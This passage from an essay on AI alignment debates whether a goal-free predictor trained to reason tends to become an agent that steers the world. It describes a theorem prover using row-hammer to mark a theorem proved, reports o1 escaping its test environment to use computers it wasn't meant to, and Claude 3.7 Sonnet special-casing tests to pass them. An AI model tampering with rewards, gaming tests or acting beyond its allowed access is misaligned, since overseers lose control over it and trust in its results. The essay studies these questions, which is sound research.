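But to arrive at the figure of 40 per cent, a mathematician would start trying to prove the theorem, and for a hard theorem the Predictor may have to do something similar. The Explainer is there partly to help with this, and it has learned which statements are worth considering. So some of the choosing happens inside the learned system, where nobody can read it directly.

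Bengio and colleagues don't deny this. They say that when a learned component chooses what to look up, the choice should count as successful only if it makes the Predictor more accurate. The component still has a standard of success, and Gwern seems right that a capable reasoner needs one. Bengio needs the narrower claim that a system can choose its thoughts to reach an answer without working to change anything else.

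### Asking for more paper

A pupil multiplying 17 by 23 runs out of paper and asks her teacher for another sheet. She still wants only the product, but she has acted on the world to get it.

The machine could do the same. Suppose that, besides the two lemmas, it has the option of borrowing ten thousand computers from a nearby university, which would raise its chance of a proof to 70 per cent. The line of code that picks the largest number now picks the computers. The choice changes only because the list has a new option, without any change to the code or any new motive for the machine.

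Byrnes makes a useful distinction. Each step of a calculation affects later steps, and would do so even if the computer were sealed off from the outside world. A step may also have effects that pass through the outside world. Byrnes calls processing "within-universe" if the outside effects that the system anticipates don't make any step more likely. Choosing the product lemma meets this condition, but borrowing the computers doesn't.

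By this test, an aim confined to a question differs from a goal about the world in what explains the system's steps. This also suggests how a system could move from the first to the second. In a trick called row-hammer, a program reads parts of a computer's memory so rapidly that nearby parts change. A theorem prover might stumble on a pattern of reading that changes a stored "unproved" to "proved". If its makers train it by trial and error, the trick earns a reward, so training will strengthen the trick and find better versions of it.

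The usual method for training a predictor instead calculates how each weight contributed to an error through the program's intended steps, which don't include row-hammer. Byrnes expects this training to be as likely to drop the trick as to keep it. He doesn't think this solves the whole problem, and he doubts that prediction alone will produce a machine as capable as a person. But if he is right about the two methods, the danger comes more from how a machine learns to choose its thoughts than from its ability to choose them.

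It also matters what the reasoner is asked for. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that has to find the best plan for reaching some goal with its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and probably the cleverest, so the best plan may well be to let it act. A request for a proof doesn't raise this problem, because a proof isn't a plan. In the 2021 debate, Ngo suggested a machine that only describes plans and never carries them out. Yudkowsky replied that most of the danger is in the search for a plan that works, and the search is the same whoever carries the plan out. This is a serious objection when the machine is asked for plans, because a plan for curing cancer that works by deceiving people is dangerous even before anyone carries it out, and even if the machine that wrote it has no goals.

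### An hour at a time

Byrnes traces the drive to gain power and resist shutdown to preferences about the future, especially the distant future, because efforts to gain power take time to produce benefits. For example, borrowing extra computers is useless to a machine that must answer within two hours if borrowing them takes a week, but a machine with ten years to prove a theorem may benefit from spending the first year acquiring computers.

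This is a reason to favour the approach in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019). Drexler objects to picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent with preferences about the world. He pictures a large collection of services that each perform some task. Each service delivers a bounded result, with bounded resources, in bounded time (Lee 2021, *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*). In a 2018 talk at EA Global, Drexler said that a base of technology isn't inherently an agent. People can use it to make agents, but these are products like any other.

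To prove the theorem about primes, one service could propose lemmas, another could spend an hour trying to prove one, and a third could check the result. Each service has a goal only until its task ends. Something must connect them, and a loop that runs them until the theorem is proved has a goal that may last for months. But the loop is a separate part of the system, and people can give it a deadline or do its job themselves.

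Ngo offers some support for this in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He observes that AI systems have met several "grand challenges", starting with chess, while being far less general than people expected. But chess is a closed domain, and it is less clear that a series of bounded services could run a research programme, which partly involves noticing that the original question was the wrong one.

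Gwern also argues on economic grounds that, because people are slow, a company that lets its system act without waiting for their approval will outdo one that doesn't. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. Both may well be right about what companies will do, but a highly capable reasoner with no goals of its own could still be possible even if nobody chooses to build one.

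### From an answer to an outcome

Both sides can agree that a good reasoner steers its thoughts towards an answer. They disagree about whether a system that learns to do this on harder and harder problems also tends to steer the world. Yudkowsky thinks it does, because both take the same skill. Bengio thinks it depends on how the system is trained.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement cites a case in which broken tests kept OpenAI's model o1 from completing a task the intended way, so it broke out of its test environment and fixed them through computers it wasn't supposed to use. The case shows that a system can move from steering its thoughts to steering its surroundings without anyone telling it to. But o1 had the means to act on other computers, and OpenAI had trained it with rewards, so the case is weak evidence about a system that lacks both. It also doesn't show that o1 wanted anything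 once the task was over.

Anthropic has reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed tests of its code by special-casing. For example, a model asked for a multiplication program might write one that prints 391 when the inputs are 17 and 23, because it predicts that the test will use those numbers. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "reward hacking" during reinforcement learning, which means earning the reward without doing what the designers wanted. Discussing this report in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes complains that people confuse reward hacking with ruthlessly pursuing outcomes in the world. A model could fake a multiplication program to pass a test without having any goal for what happens afterwards.

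*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) discusses a language model that began to produce something like deliberate thought when its developers rewarded it for solving mathematical problems. These thoughts look like a person's, but they arose only because they helped maximise reward. This supports Gwern's claim that learning to think well can be learning to act for a reward. But the reward was for correct answers, so this result doesn't show whether the model would do anything outside the problem to get them.

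Developers usually add such rewards to a model that began as a pure predictor, and try to limit the damage by penalising it for straying too far from what the predictor would do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this limit is unreliable. A cautious predictor has to assign some probability to almost anything in a situation it has never met, so the penalty rules out very little there. Bengio co-wrote the paper, and the result fits his view that rewards are the source of the trouble. It also means that somebody could turn a Predictor with no goals into an agent by training it further.

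A more direct test would separate the effects of reasoning from those of rewards. Researchers could train two systems until they were equally good at proving theorems, the first on a fixed record of proofs and the second by trial and error. They could then give both the same hard theorem and the same access to outside computers. If only the second system tried to use the computers, that would favour Bengio's explanation. If both did, and did so more often as they got better at mathematics, that would favour Yudkowsky's.
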